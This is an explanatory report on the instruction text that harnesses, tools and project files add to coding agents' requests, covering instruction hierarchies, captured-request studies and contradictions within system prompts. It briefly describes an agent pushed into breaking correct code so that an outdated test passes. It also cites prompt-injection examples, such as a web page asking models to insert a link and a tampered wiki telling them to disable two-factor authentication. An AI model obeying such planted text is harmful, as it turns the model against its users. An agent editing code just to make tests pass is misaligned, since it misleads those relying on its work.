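# How instructions added by harnesses and tools steer coding agents

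## What a coding agent reads besides the user's request

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out software tasks. It looks through a codebase, edits files, runs tests and reports what it did. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Cursor are widely used examples. The model itself only takes in text and puts out text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs the commands the model requests and returns the results.

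A coding agent's model receives the user's request, often no longer than a sentence, along with a good deal of text from the company that makes the agent, the developers of its tools and the colleagues who maintain the repository. This added text and the tool definitions make up the agent's instruction stack. It includes instructions on which tool to prefer, when to run the tests, how to word a commit message and which directories to leave alone. Most users never see the stack, though it may explain why an agent declines to edit a test file or signs a commit in a way they didn't ask for. How strongly the added text steers an agent, and whether it makes the work better or worse, depends partly on how it reaches the model.

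### The agent loop

A coding agent works in a loop:

1. The harness puts together a request, which holds the instructions, the conversation so far and a list of the available tools, and sends it to the model.
2. The model answers with plain text or with a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool and the arguments for it (a file to read, say, or a command to run).
3. If the answer is a tool call, the harness runs the tool.
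4. The harness appends the call and its result to the conversation and sends everything again.

The loop stops when the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches its limit on the number of rounds. The model keeps nothing between requests, so the harness has to resend everything the model should take into account each time.

The mechanism fits in very little code. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, presents Ark, an open-source agent for teaching and research that consists of 1,471 lines of Python. The core loop takes 18 of them. Ark's system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the maker of an agent places at the top of every request, is longer than the loop, at 33 lines. (Commercial agents send far more than that.)

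The prompt opens with "You are a coding assistant" and requires every answer to consist of a brief thought, one action, and the input for that action. The model can list files, read a file, search for text, run the tests or finish. It must not invent paths, repeat a search without need, change a file it has not read in the current run, or finish before it has enough information. It should run the tests when the task involves fixing or checking behaviour. Finally, it should follow any workspace instructions in the user prompt as local guidance.

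Valente developed this text by trial and error. The first version had 13 lines. During development, the model sometimes submitted patches to files it had never opened. This made the patches more likely to fail, so Valente added the rule about reading first.

Each request Ark sends contains the system prompt, the task, the contents of the project instructions file if there is one, a short summary of what the agent has read, searched and tested so far, and the four most recent rounds in full. Ark drops older rounds to save tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. Larger agents do something similar when a conversation grows too long, usually by replacing its older part with a summary, a step developers call compaction.

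An agent that needs twenty requests for a task sends its system prompt twenty times. Providers reduce the cost with prompt caching. They store the processed form of a request's opening and reuse it at a lower price if the next request begins with exactly the same text. A change near the top of the request eliminates that saving, which explains a lot about where harnesses put their instructions.

### The instruction surfaces

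An instruction surface is a place from which an instruction reaches the model. The system prompt is the most obvious one. According to Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude Code, the standard prompt contains guidance on tool use, security and safety, and developers can add to it or replace it. By default, Claude Code records the system prompt at a session's first request and reuses that record until the next compaction. A developer who edits the prompt and resumes an old session may see no change in behaviour because the model has not received the edit.

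A coding agent also reads tool descriptions, which explain what each tool does and when and how to call it. The agent's maker writes the descriptions of built-in tools, and outside authors write those of tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for plugging external programs into agents. Some descriptions go well beyond explaining how to use the tool. For example, the description of Claude Code's Bash tool, which runs shell commands, contains Claude Code's built-in instructions on commits and pull requests, and these reach the model even when a developer has replaced the entire system prompt. Anthropic gives the example of a developer whose own prompt asks for commit messages without trailers. Claude Code's attribution setting still adds an instruction to end each message with a "Co-Authored-By" line, so the model receives contradictory instructions for the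 same commit.

The people who work on a repository write project instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and the harness loads them at the start of a session. These files hold conventions that apply everywhere in the project. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2026), a memo in a Thoughtworks series on generative AI, gives "we use yarn, not npm" as a typical line. Some harnesses also support narrower rule files that load only when the agent touches matching files, so advice on shell scripts isn't loaded while the agent works on a web page.

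A skill is a packaged set of instructions for one kind of job, such as using a company's issue tracker. At first, the model gets only the skill's name and a short description, which keeps the request short. The full text enters the conversation when the model judges the skill relevant or the user calls for it. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* sorts these features by who decides to load them (the model, a human or the agent software) and points out that when the model decides, nobody can be sure it will load the text when it should. Only the agent software acts at predictable moments, for example through hooks, which are scripts that run at set events such as every file edit.

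### Message roles and system reminders

The text in a request is not one undivided block. It consists of messages, and each message has a role, a label for its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, distinguishes five. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the end user, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from programs that the model has called. The application sets these labels; the model does not. (The terms clash a little with ordinary usage here. When an independent company builds a coding agent on an OpenAI model, its "system prompt" counts as a developer message.)

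A message in the user role may contain text that no user typed, and in coding agents it very often does. OpenAI also describes the role as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model".

Claude Code, for example, inserts short pieces of text called system reminders into the conversation and leaves the system prompt unchanged. Anthropic documents this practice in detail. A reminder may contain the contents of the CLAUDE.md files, the list of available skills, the output of hooks, a note that a file has changed on disk since the model read it, or a suggestion to update a task list that hasn't changed for several turns. On some models, the harness sends a reminder as a separate message in the system role. Otherwise, it puts the reminder inside a user-role message, between tags that label it as a system reminder. The message stream that a developer's code receives omits the reminders,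 so reading them requires logging the raw requests.

Harnesses put some of this material in user messages instead of the system prompt, partly because working directories and project files differ between users. If these details were at the top of the request, users could not share a cached prompt. Some material also isn't available at the start, such as a note about a changed file, which makes sense only after the change. Anthropic acknowledges that an instruction has "marginally less weight" with the model in a user message than in the system prompt. It doesn't say how much less, but experiments on which instructions agents obey give a better idea of such differences.

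Claude Code's standard prompt has a sentence explaining to the model what a reminder is. A developer who substitutes a custom prompt loses that sentence. Anthropic advises adding a new one, because otherwise nothing in the prompt identifies the reminders as coming from the application and not from the user.

Reminders can also repeat old instructions. Pydantic's *System Reminders*, the documentation of a component for building agents in Python, describes this as a way to counter "instruction fade", in which a model drifts from its initial guidance over many rounds of tool use. A developer can have a reminder appear at every third request, or only when some condition is met. For example, "Wrap up soon" can appear once a run has passed twenty steps. Pydantic places the text at the end of the request, after the cached part, where it costs little and is the most recent text the model has received.

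By default, such a reminder lasts for a single request. A developer can make it permanent, but copies then accumulate unless the developer sets a limit or skips repeats. For example, a reminder added at every tenth request leaves six copies in a run of sixty. Pydantic recommends putting a rule that never changes and must hold at every step in the agent's standing instructions instead of a reminder. Pydantic sends the developer's reminders as system prompts. If a second model watches the run, its text goes into the user role, after a fixed note that identifies its source and ranks it below both the developer's instructions and the user's request.

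### One small task in two requests

Suppose a programmer working on billing software types "fix this failing test: test_late_fee" into a coding agent. The table shows an invented, much shortened version of what the model has received by the second request.

| Text | Author | Position | First sent in |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a coding agent. Run the tests before you report success." | Maker of the agent | System prompt | Request 1 |
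| "run_command: runs a shell command. Do not commit unless the user asks." | Maker of the agent | Tool description | Request 1 |
| "Run tests with pytest -q. Do not edit files in tests/." | Project maintainers | Project instruction file, in a user-role message | Request 1 |
| "changelog: how to write release notes for this project" | Project maintainers | List of skills, in a user-role message | Request 1 |
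| "fix this failing test: test_late_fee" | The user | User-role message | Request 1 |
| A call to run_command with "pytest -q" | The model | Assistant-role message | Request 2 |
| "test_late_fee failed: expected 5.00, got 0.00" | The test program | Tool-role message | Request 2 |
| "This branch is close to release. Keep changes small." | Project maintainers, through a hook | System reminder, in a user-role message | Request 2 |

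In the first turn, the harness sends the first five rows, and the model responds with a tool call to run "pytest -q" because the project instruction file names that command. The harness runs the tests and adds three rows: the call, the output, and a reminder from a hook that the maintainers set to run after every command. It then sends all eight rows. In the second turn, the model makes another tool call, a small edit to the function that computes late fees. The model doesn't open the skill for release notes because the task doesn't require it.

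The user's request, "Fix this failing test", would by itself have allowed the agent to change the number that the test expects. The maintainers' line about the tests directory rules that out, which probably helps the user here. But if the company had abolished late fees last week, the test would be outdated, and the same line would push the agent towards breaking correct code to make the test pass. The user may not know that the line exists, and so might not understand why the agent made such a strange edit.

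### Why the text has force, and whose text comes first

Nothing in the loop forces a model to follow these instructions. Ark's prompt forbids invented paths, but the model complies only as far as its training has made it likely to follow instructions. Ark's code separately checks paths and always rejects those outside its temporary workspace.

Developers deliberately train that inclination into their models. OpenAI fine-tunes its models on inputs formatted as conversations and trains them to align with the Model Spec, though it says its production models do not yet fully reflect it. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, plays "a crucial role in our training process".

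Instructions can conflict, so developers also train models to rank them by source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, gave this ranking its usual name. It puts system messages first, user messages second, and text from tools and other third parties last. A model should follow instructions from a lower source when they agree with those from higher sources and ignore them when they conflict.

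OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec has a finer scale, which it calls the chain of command:

1. Root: rules in the Spec that no message can override.
2. System: rules that OpenAI sets in the Spec or in system messages.
3. Developer: instructions from the company that builds the application.
4. User: instructions from the end user.
5. Guideline: defaults that context alone can override, without an explicit instruction.
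6. No authority: tool output, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted text in any message.

If two instructions at the same level contradict each other, the later one overrides the earlier one. Under the Spec, a system or developer message lists and documents the tools, so a tool description presumably has the same authority as that message, while the tool's output has none.

OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version groups the guidance around five values and asks for good judgement in situations that instructions do not address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the order of authority, in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in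 *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found this hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". However, the principle on controlling side effects, which matters for agents that can delete files, has moved from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it.

Anthropic names three "principals" for Claude: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its API, and the end users. These match OpenAI's top four levels fairly well. Tools are not principals. The rank of a project instruction file is less clear. Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md in the conversation, where text has slightly less weight, which suggests a low rank. But it introduces the file with a line saying, in effect, that its instructions override default behaviour, which suggests a high rank.

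Tool output ranks last because attackers can plant instructions in it. Anyone can write a web page that contains text addressed to language models. In one of OpenAI's examples, a web page contains a request that any visiting model add a certain link to its answer; in another, a tampered company wiki contains directions to turn off two-factor authentication. Security researchers call such planted text prompt injection. The defence against it also affects well-meant instructions from makers and maintainers, because an agent often encounters both kinds by opening a file.

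OpenAI handles instructions in files and tool output through implied permission. When a user asks a coding assistant for a feature, OpenAI assumes the user also wants it to respect the AGENTS and README files and any relevant code comments, even when they arrive as tool output. The model should ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask first when an instruction may be intended but could do serious damage. In the remaining cases, it should make its best guess and state its assumption. An AGENTS.md file in the current directory deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

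The authority of a project's instructions can depend on how the harness supplies them to the model. If the harness pastes AGENTS.md into a user-role message as plain text, as Ark does, its contents have the user's authority under the Spec. If the model opens the same file with a tool, the contents have no authority by default and gain some only if the model infers that the user would want them followed.

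## What captured requests show about the text harnesses add

The assembled text is hard to see. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its chat apps but not the one for Claude Code, as Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. Many other agents have public source code, but that code builds each prompt from conditional pieces, and it takes work to find out which pieces reach the model. Intercepting a request before it reaches the provider is more direct.

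Paixão, Tavares and colleagues did this in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) for 1,886 releases of five agents: Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, Alibaba's Qwen Code, and Anomaly's OpenCode.

### Capturing and sorting the text

The researchers started with all 1,911 stable releases of the five agents published on npm, a public registry of software packages, before August 25, 2026. They installed each release in a fresh container with an empty working directory, pointed it at a local server instead of the model provider, and gave it the prompt "I AM THE USER PROMPT". The server saved the first request to the main model that contained this phrase. The researchers filtered out requests to helper models, which some agents send the prompt to first, for example to get a title for the session. Twenty-five releases failed before sending anything, mostly OpenCode releases that couldn't set up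 a model provider in the test environment.

The researchers split the text into 349,404 segments, roughly one per sentence, and sorted these by purpose into twelve categories. Most of the categories are for directives, meaning text about what the model must do, avoid or prefer. Others are for facts, such as the working directory or the list of available skills. A language model, GLM 5.3 Flash, did the sorting. To check it, two of the researchers independently sorted 12,862 segments from 66 requests, and a third settled their disagreements. GLM's choices matched the resulting human labels on 93.4% of segments. On Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, GLM scored 0.92 against those labels, while the two humans scored 0.75 against each other. Any weak point is probably in the categories, since careful readers don't always apply them in the same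 way.

The researchers measured the length of the tool definitions but did not classify their contents, so their analysis leaves out the many instructions in tool descriptions.

The captures were also made under rather artificial conditions. The agents ran in an empty directory with no project instruction files, used nearly all their default settings, and received a prompt that gave them nothing to do. Many reminders, the full text of skills and the output of tools arrive only in later requests. Piebald, which tracks Claude Code's prompts from release to release, listed 515 of them in June 2026, and a first request contains only some of these. *How Claude Code Builds a System Prompt* (2026) uses leaked source code to explain that a harness decides at run time which pieces to include, so a capture shows only one of many possible outcomes.

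### What fills the first request

The user's prompt made up less than 0.1% of each agent's latest captured request. The prompt was very short, but the requests ranged from 29,387 characters in OpenCode to 124,873 in Qwen Code, so even a detailed prompt of 500 characters would have made up less than 2% of any of them. The proportions change as a session goes on and the conversation fills with file contents and test results.

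Tool definitions take up most of the request for three of the five agents. The table gives the figures for each agent's latest captured release. Its last four columns show shares of the instruction text, which excludes tool definitions.

| Agent | Releases captured | Tool definitions (share of request) | Communication with the user | Engineering | Tool use | Permissions and risky operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
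| Claude Code | 493 | 77.4% | 13.8% | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| Codex | 174 | 40.5% | 39.1% | 13.3% | 19.8% | 1.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 192 | 18.9% | 6.5% | 19.7% | 27.7% | 2.6% |
| OpenCode | 907 | 63.2% | 38.0% | 21.8% | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| Qwen Code | 120 | 72.3% | 23.3% | 9.0% | 19.6% | 12.2% |

The latest captured Claude Code request, from release 2.1.243, has 74,078 characters. Its 20 tool definitions account for 57,346 of these and the system prompt for 9,517, or 13%, so reading the system prompt alone misses most of what the model receives. The description of one tool, Workflow, has 19,290 characters, more than everything outside the tool definitions combined. It restricts the tool to cases where the user explicitly asks for several agents to work together. The test prompt did not ask for this, so the longest piece of text in the request was about a tool the model was not supposed to use.

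But 77% is probably too high for many people who were using Claude Code at the time, because a feature called tool search holds back many tool definitions until the model looks for them. In the captures, release 2.1.69 replaced 18 tool definitions with a single ToolSearch tool, and the request shrank from 77,601 characters to 20,380. A day later, release 2.1.70 brought the definitions back. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists a fix in 2.1.70 for errors that occurred when people connected through a third-party gateway. Claude Code would now detect such a connection and turn off the part of tool search that caused the errors. The researchers' local server was presumably such a connection, which would explain why the definitions came back.

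Anthropic's documentation, *Tool search*, fits this reading. Before version 2.1.304, Claude Code disabled tool search when requests went through a gateway, unless the user had turned it on. All the captured releases are older than that. People who connected directly to Anthropic may therefore have kept the shorter request throughout, although core tools such as Bash, Read and Edit always load at the start.

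The instruction text is mostly directives. For each agent, their median share across all releases is between 89% and 96%. Guidance on communication, engineering and tool use together accounts for 73% to 78%, while guidance on permissions and risky operations accounts for 2% to 6%. In four of the five agents, more of the text covers how the model should talk to the user than how it should write code.

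Claude Code's latest release departs from this pattern. Directives make up only 54% of its instruction text, and lists of skills and subagents (separate model sessions the agent can delegate work to) make up another 37%. Engineering guidance has shrunk to 1.1%, or fewer than 200 characters.

The researchers warn that these shares describe only how much text there is, and that finding out its effects would take controlled experiments. A short ban on commits could easily change an agent's behaviour more than 19,000 characters about a tool it never calls.

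The captures also show that a message's role label doesn't always identify who wrote it. Gemini CLI and Qwen Code put much of their factual background, such as details of the environment, into user-role messages. Both sometimes add an assistant-role message that reads "Got it. Thanks for the context!" The harness supplies all of this text, so a researcher who relied on role labels in session logs would wrongly attribute the background to the user and the thanks to the model.

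### How the text changes between releases

Between the first and latest captures, requests grew 7.8-fold in Codex, 4.5-fold in Qwen Code, 2.3-fold in Claude Code and 1.4-fold in Gemini CLI. OpenCode's shrank by almost a quarter. Most of the growth in Qwen Code came from tool definitions, which went from 9,317 characters to 90,317, with 65,282 added in release 0.21.2 alone.

Only 29% of updates changed a segment or a tool definition, not counting details such as dates and version numbers, which the researchers masked. The median change was between 0.6% and 2.0% of the request. In each agent, between five and ten updates account for half of all the characters edited over its history. Developers mostly add or delete whole segments instead of rewording them. Over the period, they added about 306,000 characters of instruction text and removed about 264,000, for a net growth of about 42,000.

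Some of the text came from competitors. In June 2025, 87% of OpenCode's segments also appeared word for word in Claude Code, and later that year up to 90% matched Codex. Qwen Code began as an offshoot of Gemini CLI and then adopted Claude Code's guidance on to-do lists and memory. By August 2026, this overlap had almost disappeared, and at least 95% of each agent's segments appeared in none of the others.

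Some of these instructions leave visible traces in people's repositories. In 492 of the 493 Claude Code captures, the description of the Bash tool contains an instruction to add a "Co-Authored-By: Claude" line to commit messages. OpenCode had a similar instruction in 312 of its 907 captures and dropped it in August 2025. The researchers found nothing like it in Codex, Gemini CLI or Qwen Code. These differences affect research on how much code agents write, because searching for such markers will find some agents' work much more easily than others'. One dataset, AIDev, identifies Claude Code's pull requests by the "Co-Authored-By" line. Users can also prevent the marker from being added, since Anthropic says a setting available since release 2.1.69 removes the built-in instructions on commits and pull requests.

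Claude Code's policy on code comments changed five times. The strictest version, "DO NOT ADD ***ANY*** COMMENTS unless asked", appears in 186 captures, from release 0.2.49 to 1.0.128. Anthropic loosened it with version 2.0 in September 2025. Since release 2.1.154, the instruction has been to match the comment density of the surrounding code. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* attributes this change to newer models' better judgement.

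*Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), which compares the prompt text before and after the update, shows that version 2.0 brought both a new model, Sonnet 4.5, and a revised system prompt, cut from 188 lines to 169. A researcher who noticed that Claude Code wrote more comments in late 2025 than it had in the summer couldn't tell, by comparing code from before and after the update, whether the new model or the revised prompt was responsible.

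Users' impressions have the same problem. In *cchistory*, which announces a tool for comparing Claude Code's prompts across versions, Zechner (2025) reports that changes to the prompts and tool definitions tend to show up as more or less efficient tool use. A heavy user may well be right about that, but a new release usually changes many other things too.

### The reasons developers give

Developers normally explain a change in a commit message or pull request, so Paixão and colleagues looked there for the reasons behind the revisions. They left out Claude Code because its development history is private. For the other four agents, they used an AI agent to trace each revision through the project's history, because the edit that caused it is often elsewhere in the code. For example, changing one line can make the harness load a different prompt file, which gives the model completely new instructions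 even though nobody edited either prompt file. Two reviewers checked 798 of the links between revisions and their origins and found 795 correct.

The tracing led to 496 changes: 440 pull requests and 56 separate commits. Only 48% of the changes came with an explanation of why the instructions changed. Another 42% came with a reason only for the accompanying code change, such as a new feature, and the remaining 10% had no stated reason. Separate commits were the worst documented, with no reason given for 21 of the 56.

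Where developers stated a reason, it was most often the model's behaviour (150 cases), followed by new features (127) and routine maintenance (102). The behavioural fixes are also the ones developers explain properly. One example is a Gemini CLI pull request described as "Fix issue where Gemini CLI can make changes when simply asked a question".

Safety or security came up in only 13 cases. Among the 24 explained changes to text about permissions and risky operations, safety was the stated reason for just two, and the model's behaviour for 13. Developers may think about safety more often than they mention it. The Gemini CLI fix, for example, protects users from edits they never asked for, and its author could reasonably have called it a safety measure. Without an explanation, a maintainer who comes across an odd rule a year later can't tell whether it still prevents something bad or was a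 workaround for a model that nobody uses any more.

### Where the rules of different harnesses disagree

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, worked from source code instead of captured requests. They compared eleven harnesses as of July 2026, including all of the five above except Qwen Code, and for eight of the eleven they also had copies from April. Source code contains text that most people's agents never send. Claude Code's, for instance, has numeric limits on the length of answers, such as 100 words for a closing summary, but only Anthropic's internal builds use them, as an experiment. Everyone else's version has more general advice. (The researchers had to rely on Claude Code source from a leak in March 2026, and they call this the least reproducible part of their study.)

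Nine of the eleven harnesses have explicit rules about brevity. OpenCode's default prompt requires answers of fewer than four lines and recommends single words where possible. Mistral Vibe sets a limit of 150 words for most tasks and bans words such as "robust" and "seamless". The main prompt of OpenHands, an open-source agent, doesn't mention length. Mini-SWE-Agent, a minimal research agent, has no length rule and doesn't need one, because its format allows only one thought and one command per turn.

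Mistral Vibe bans emoji completely, including in code comments and commit messages, while Claude Code allows them if the user asks and Gemini CLI has no rule. OpenCode's rule varies by model because it picks one of nine base prompts according to the model's name. The prompt for Claude permits emoji on request, the one for GPT models forbids them, and an older one for GPT-4-era models recommends them as status markers.

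The differences in autonomy have larger consequences. Six of the harnesses have a version of a rule against doing more than the user asked. Claude Code's rule covers extra features, refactoring and unrequested "improvements", and Codex's prompt for GPT-5.2 includes an instruction to leave unrelated bugs alone. Pi, a deliberately minimal harness, has no such rule and leaves these decisions to the user's instruction files.

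The rules on commits changed fastest. In April, most of the harnesses that mentioned commits forbade the model to make one unless the user asked. By July, Claude Code, OpenCode and an agent called Hermes still did. Mistral Vibe had replaced its ban with instructions on how to commit, including a mandatory co-author line. The prompt that Codex uses for the GPT-5.6 models no longer contained the word "commit". None of the eleven harnesses permits the model to push changes to a shared repository without being asked.

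Someone who switches models can therefore get different rules without changing or updating the harness. This also limits what the captured requests show, because Paixão and colleagues ran every OpenCode release and most Codex releases with GPT-5. OpenCode would have sent a different base prompt to Claude. Codex downloads its prompts from OpenAI as part of a list of models, so OpenAI can change them without releasing a new version of Codex, and even an exact release number may not identify the instructions that a user's model received.

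Barbaste and colleagues argue that rules of behaviour are moving out of prose, where the model reads them, and into configuration, where the harness enforces them. The difference matters because a written rule can describe a check that the code doesn't perform. According to the description of OpenCode's edit tool, the tool will fail if the model hasn't read the file first, but the researchers found no such check in the tool's code. Hermes does enforce a similar kind of rule, making the model continue if it has edited code and tries to finish without fresh evidence that the code works.

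There is decent evidence that enforcement has grown. Nine of the eleven harnesses now support hooks, which in April were mostly limited to Claude Code, and Codex lets companies set limits that users and projects can't loosen. The evidence that enforcement is replacing written instructions is weaker. The main example is Codex's old rule against commits, which was supposedly replaced by a setting called codex_git_commit. But the same study reports that this setting only ever controlled how commits credit the agent, and that by July it did nothing, so OpenAI dropped the rule without replacing it. Mistral Vibe replaced its old hard rules with a seven-level ranking of instructions, which is still text in the prompt. In the captured requests, the text about permissions and risky operations did not shrink in any of the five agents between the first release and the latest, and in Qwen Code it grew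 by 3,400 characters.

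## Contradictions found by reading agents' system prompts

Two rules in the same prompt can also contradict each other. A compiler rejects many such errors in code, but nothing similar checks a prompt. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) presents a method for finding these conflicts and applies it to the prompts of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The first version came out in March 2026, and a corrected version from October withdraws several claims about how the study was run, including claims about the checks behind its findings.

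### Checking blocks in pairs

The first half of the method compares parts of a prompt with each other. Mason used it only on Claude Code, release 2.1.50, whose prompt runs to 1,490 lines including tool descriptions. It has four steps:

1. Split the prompt into blocks of consecutive text. Claude Code's prompt gave 56.
2. Label each block by tier (system, domain or application), category (such as identity, security or workflow), modality (mandate, prohibition, guidance or information) and scope (the topics or tools it governs).
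3. Discard pairs that can't interfere, for example because their scopes don't overlap. This cuts about 15,680 possible checks to between 100 and 200.
4. Test the remaining pairs against five rules, which look for contradictions, overlaps, word-for-word duplicates, unclear priorities and hidden dependencies.

Ordinary code can find duplicates and unclear priority markers, but the other three rules need a language model, at least in part. The labels alone can still flag many suspicious pairs, such as a mandate and a prohibition that govern the same tool. By Mason's count, a program could have found 20 of the 21 problems in Claude Code's prompt without a model.

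| Type | Number | Example | Mason's severity rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 4 | Always use the to-do list tool; never use it during a commit | 4 critical |
| Overlap | 13 | The rule to read a file before editing it appears in three places | 3 major, 10 minor |
| Unclear priority | 2 | Run tool calls in parallel; follow the commit steps in order | 2 minor |
| Hidden dependency | 2 | Plan mode restricts the file-editing tools; a general rule bans shell commands for file operations | 2 minor |

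Mason labelled these 21 patterns by hand, and nobody else repeated the labelling. The same labels are both the result and the standard for judging the method, so nobody knows how many conflicts the method misses or how many of the 21 another reader would reject. For example, Mason describes the plan mode combination as a "dead zone" in which the agent has no permitted way to edit files, but preventing edits is arguably the purpose of a planning mode.

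Most of the patterns are overlaps, many of which just repeat a rule. Mason worries that somebody will edit one copy and forget the others. Some of the repetition was probably deliberate, since Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models sometimes had to be given an instruction more than once. With newer models, repetition can cause problems even when the copies agree. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* advises developers to state each rule once, because repeating an instruction such as "ask first" can make the model request approval for safe actions that the user already expects.

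### Letting models read freely

Rules only catch the kinds of problem they were written to catch. Mason therefore also gave each prompt to a series of language models and asked them, in deliberately vague terms, to read it and note anything interesting. Each model received the earlier models' notes and an instruction not to repeat them. It then rated its own findings on a four-step scale from "curious" to "alarming" and voted on whether another model should read the prompt.

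Ten models read Claude Code's prompt and produced 116 findings. Two models produced 15 findings on Codex, and three produced 21 on Gemini CLI, for a total of 152. The models rated 14 findings as alarming: 12 in Claude Code, two in Gemini CLI and none in Codex. The readings cost 27 cents in total, not counting one that ran on a subscription.

The total of 152 counts remarks, 41 of which have the lowest rating. Models can also invent problems. The first version of *Arbiter* named two safeguards against this, human review and agreement between models, but the corrected version withdraws both. Mason read the findings but recorded no verdict on any of them, and the models were instructed not to repeat each other's findings, so they could hardly confirm them.

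The totals for the three agents aren't comparable either, because Mason stopped the Claude Code readings after three consecutive votes to stop, but stopped the other two series after one. On Claude Code, the sixth model added 5 findings, the seventh added 20, and the last two added 14 and 8 even though both voted to stop. More readings would probably have produced more findings for Codex and Gemini CLI too.

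One of the two alarming findings about Gemini CLI concerns memory. The agent has a tool for saving a user's preferences, but during compaction the model writes its summary in a fixed format that has no field for them. Mason concludes that the summary always deletes saved preferences, and treats a bug that Google fixed in the same part of the program as confirmation. But Google's bug report was about an infinite loop in summarisation and didn't mention lost preferences. Whether users lose anything also depends on whether the harness reloads the preferences from somewhere else, which we can't tell from the wording of the summary prompt.

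### What the agent has to decide

The clearest of Mason's cases is the to-do list contradiction. Claude Code's general instructions require the model to use TodoWrite, its to-do list tool, "VERY frequently" and "ALWAYS", but the instructions for commits and pull requests include "NEVER use TodoWrite". The prompt states the requirement twice and the ban twice, once for commits and once for pull requests, so pairing each requirement with each ban gives all four critical contradictions.

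Suppose a user asks the agent to fix three bugs and commit the result. The agent can keep a list while it fixes the bugs, but when it reaches the commit, it has to decide whether the ban is an exception to the general rule. Most people would say it is, because the ban would otherwise have no purpose. It is less obvious where the exception ends. If "commit the changes" is the last item on the list, the agent must also decide whether it may tick that item off after committing.

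A contradiction in Gemini CLI's prompt, found during the free reading, is harder to resolve. One rule requires a one-sentence explanation before every tool call, while another limits output to fewer than three lines and forbids "mechanical tool-use narration". Mason considers it impossible to follow both in any task that takes several tool calls.

That depends on how the agent reads the two rules. If an agent has to open four files and run the tests, one sentence before each call fits easily within a limit that applies to each message. If the limit applies to the whole answer, five sentences are probably too many. The agent also has to decide whether "I'm opening the settings file to find the port number" counts as an explanation or as narration. Neither rule is clearly an exception to the other, so two sensible readers could choose differently, and the user could see an explanation before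 every call or almost none.

This clash may also be rarer than it looks, because Mason assembled Gemini CLI's prompt with every optional feature turned on. Some of its sections might seldom appear together in practice.

### Switching the instructions on and off

A contradiction in a system prompt doesn't necessarily change what an agent does. In a follow-up study, *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) removed blocks from the same Claude Code prompt and measured how well models followed the rest.

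Of the 56 blocks, 22 could be removed without breaking the tools or the security policy. Mason wrote one test message for each of these 22 to check whether a model obeys it, and ran each test three times. Some tests were mechanical, such as a check for emoji. In others, the model under test judged its own answer. The paper gives the number of self-judged tests as 7 in one place and 18 in another. Scores run from 0 to 1.

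The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash 2.0, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Medium 3.1. Each received the prompt in English, Mandarin, French and Spanish, while the test messages stayed in English. With the full English prompt, average scores ranged from 0.726 for Mistral to 0.853 for Haiku.

The removal results that Mason reports come from Haiku. In English, removing any one of the 22 blocks lowered the average score. The largest drop, 0.140, came from removing the ban on time estimates. Removing the second statement of the TodoWrite mandate, which is one side of two of the "critical" contradictions, lowered the score by 0.090. If those contradictions had been lowering the score much, removing one side should have raised it. The drop also seems too large to come only from the test for the missing block, because a single test falling from 1 to 0 would lower an average over 22 tests by just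 0.045.

This is only moderately good evidence that the prompt worked well as a whole. With three runs per test, individual scores are noisy. All the removals were presumably compared with the same runs of the full prompt, so if those runs scored high by chance, every block would look useful.

The test for the commit rule comes closest to measuring a contradiction directly. Given the same text in English, Haiku kept TodoWrite out of the commit every time and scored 1.00, while Gemini Flash scored 0.00. But Mason doesn't report how Gemini Flash behaves when the mandate is removed and the ban stays, so it may have ignored the ban for a reason other than the contradiction. The paper also has no separate results for the 21 flagged pairs, so it is unclear whether they cause more trouble than unflagged ones.

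Haiku scored 1.00 on the commit rule in English but 0.00 in the Mandarin translation. Both versions contain the same contradiction, so the contradiction alone can't explain the failure. When Mason rewrote the ban as a list of plain statements like "Disabled: TodoWrite", Haiku's Mandarin score rose to 1.00. Across the four models, the rewrite cut the variation between languages by 81% (p = 0.045).

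In Spanish, removing most blocks raised Haiku's average score, as if the commands were interfering with each other. After Mason turned three Spanish commands into statements, the average effect of removing blocks in pairs fell from +0.010 to −0.055, so the instructions again seemed to support each other. Mason attributes this to commands carrying different social force in different languages.

The explanation is possible, but the rewriting changed more than the grammatical mood. It also made the commit rule a flat list with a separate entry for each tool, and that layout might have made the difference. Gemini Flash produced the translations, and no native speaker checked them. The finding is more useful than the explanation, because it shows that a model can fail to follow a rule in one form and follow it perfectly in another, with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

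### Clashes in real sessions

Anthropic read transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code and found several conflicting messages within single requests, such as "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". These came from the system prompt, skills and users. Anthropic believes Claude can generally work out what the user wants, but has to think more carefully before it acts.

The transcripts show that conflicting instructions reach the model during real work, but Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts it read, how often Claude got the answer wrong, or how much extra thinking the conflicts caused.

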